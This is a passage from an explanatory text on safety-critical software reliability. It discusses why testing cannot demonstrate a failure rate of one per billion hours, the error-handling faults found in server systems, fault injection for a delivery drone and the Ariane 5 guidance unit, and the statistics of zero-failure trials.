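This rate equals 600 errors per billion hours. The usual target for failures that could destroy an airliner is about one per billion flight hours, so errors in 100 unprotected bytes could exceed it even if the code had no bugs. The actual failure rate depends on the type of memory and on how many of the errors cause such a failure.

L104's problem is not evidence that following DO-178C is useless. DO-248C, a supplement to the standard, lists protections against flipped bits, including triple copies, checksums, watchdogs and repeated calculations. The dive happened so soon after L104's release that Daniels takes it as a sign that flipped bits are fairly common and that most aircraft software copes with them. But the listed protections are all error handling, so a team that follows the guidance writes more error-handling code.

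### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli of NASA explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) why testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. At that rate, the first failure would take on average about 114,000 years to appear on one computer, or 114 years on a thousand computers running at once. Fixing a bug found during the test produces a new program, and the hours already run are no longer direct evidence about it.

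Using two separately developed programs doesn't avoid the long testing needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Testing each program to one failure in 100,000 hours is feasible, since a hundred computers can accumulate that many hours in six weeks. If the programs failed independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that engineers can't assume independence, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how often the programs fail together takes as long as testing a single program to one failure in 10 billion hours.

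Records from aircraft in service help, but are also too short. Airbus A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours when the ATSB investigated the dive of Qantas flight 72. That is less than 3% of a billion hours, and it was enough to reveal a dangerous software flaw.

Testing is more useful when the required reliability is lower. A delivery drone flying over empty fields might be allowed one dangerous software failure per 10,000 hours, a rate that a test fleet can demonstrate in a few months. For airliners, DO-178C relies on evidence of careful development because nobody can directly measure whether the software is reliable enough. That evidence is a reasonable basis for judging software, but it doesn't justify leaving out a backup by assuming the software will never fail.

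### Faults in the error handlers

An extra handler does not necessarily make a vehicle safer. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan and colleagues examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five systems that store or process data on servers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. They classed 48 as catastrophic because those failures affected all or most users.

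In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had correctly signalled an error that did not have to be fatal, but then handled it wrongly:

| What went wrong | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only recorded it | 25% |
| The handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% |
| The programmer had left a note to finish the handler later | 2% |
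| Another mistake in the handler that simple tests would have found | 23% |
| A mistake in the handler that was harder to find | 34% |
| A cause other than error handling | 8% |

Simple tests of the error handling could therefore have found the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. The team also wrote a tool that looks for the kinds of mistake in the first three rows. Developers of the systems it examined confirmed or fixed 143 of the problems it found.

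The percentages do not apply to flight software. Much of the server code had never run in a test with the relevant error, whereas Level A testing must execute the code in every handler. The sample also contained only failures, so it cannot measure how often handlers prevented them. The study does not support leaving handlers out either, because the original error in each case would still have occurred without one.

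The kinds of error-handling mistakes found in server software also occur in vehicles. Ariane 5's inertial reference units shut down on any exception, however harmless, much like the server handlers that caught too many errors. Fewer, more thoroughly tested handlers are likely to be safer than many that rarely run.

### How to test the error handling

Handlers for rare faults may not run for years, so testers have to cause the faults themselves. This is called fault injection. For the delivery drone, a test plan might include:

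| Injected fault | Method | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| No echo for 10 seconds | A simulated rangefinder sends 65,535 | The drone uses the barometer and stays airborne |
| A flipped bit in the stored tilt | A debugging tool changes the memory | The software restores the value within one control cycle |
| A hung navigation task | The task enters an endless loop | The task restarts while the drone stays level |
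| No echo during that restart | Both faults together | The drone descends under its simple controller |

Each test needs to specify the required result for the whole drone, because code coverage measures only which lines have run. A handler that records an error and does nothing else can have full coverage.

Tests should run the real computer in a closed loop, where its commands move a simulated vehicle and the vehicle's new position determines the next sensor readings. If testers only replay recorded readings, a wrong motor command does not change what the computer receives next, so a drone could command a crash and continue to receive data from a normal flight.

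Engineers can include the real guidance unit in ground tests even though a test bench cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration. The Ariane Board described one method that mounts the unit on a turntable to exercise its gyroscopes and feeds in artificial acceleration signals. A second method uses artificial signals for both the gyroscopes and acceleration, which is cheaper but depends more on the accuracy of the simulation. Both methods run the unit's complete software. Ariane 5's engineers chose the cheaper method but abandoned it in 1992 and simulated the units instead. The Board considered their reasons technically valid, but thought it better to give up some accuracy than to leave out the real unit.

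**Tests should make every handler run.** Injecting faults from outside the computer, through its sensor connections or power supply, is best because adding test code changes the program. Testers need a debugging tool to trigger handlers for faults they can't cause from outside, such as a damaged internal table. Testing is easier when many checks share a few responses. Testing each of Curiosity's 39 responses 300 times would take 11,700 trials, compared with 300,000 for 1,000 separate responses.

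**Measure false trips.** Testers also need to run the system without faults and count how often a handler acts anyway. Suppose the drone gives up a delivery and lands when its laser and barometer disagree by more than a set limit. Tests with three limits might give these invented results:

| Limit | False trips in 1,000 normal flights | Injected errors detected, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 40 | 299 |
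| 2 metres | 3 | 291 |
| 4 metres | 0 | 240 |

If a real height error occurs once in 10,000 flights and every missed error causes a crash, about ten such errors would occur in 100,000 flights. A 1-metre limit would lead to about 0.03 crashes and 4,000 unnecessary landings, a 2-metre limit to about 0.3 crashes and 300 unnecessary landings, and a 4-metre limit to about two crashes. The best limit depends on how dangerous an unnecessary landing is. If one in 1,000 injures someone, the 1-metre limit would cause about four more injuries than the 2-metre limit and prevent about 0.3 crashes.

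### What 300 trials without a failure show

A handler that passes every trial may still fail occasionally. If it fails in 1% of cases, the chance that it passes 300 independent trials is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A handler that fails at least 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. After 300 successes, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any large number of trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The 4-metre limit in the last table caused no false trips in 1,000 flights, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 300 in 100,000.

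If one trial fails, the limit rises, and testers would need about 474 trials with no other failure to reach the same 1%. Repairing the handler and then counting only the successes from before the repair would be misleading, because those trials tested a different program.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the faults the vehicle will meet. If testers repeat 30 different faults ten times each and the software responds the same way to every repeat of a fault, they have only 30 useful trials, and the limit is about 10%. The testers must also recognise every failure, including a normal-looking landing in the wrong garden.

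Fault injection can demonstrate lower failure rates than waiting for natural faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and its handler fails less than 1% of the time, the fault causes a failure less than once in 100,000 hours. To reach one failure in a billion hours, the handler could fail only once in a million faults. Showing this would take about 3 million trials without a failure, which a hundred test benches could finish in three weeks at one minute per trial.

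This result covers only the faults that testers inject, so it does not overturn Butler and Finelli's argument. A million trials with single spikes in angle of attack would not have revealed the A330's flaw, which needed two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. If the testers had injected pairs of spikes at random intervals, and one interval in a hundred was dangerous, 300 trials would have had about a 95% chance of revealing the flaw.
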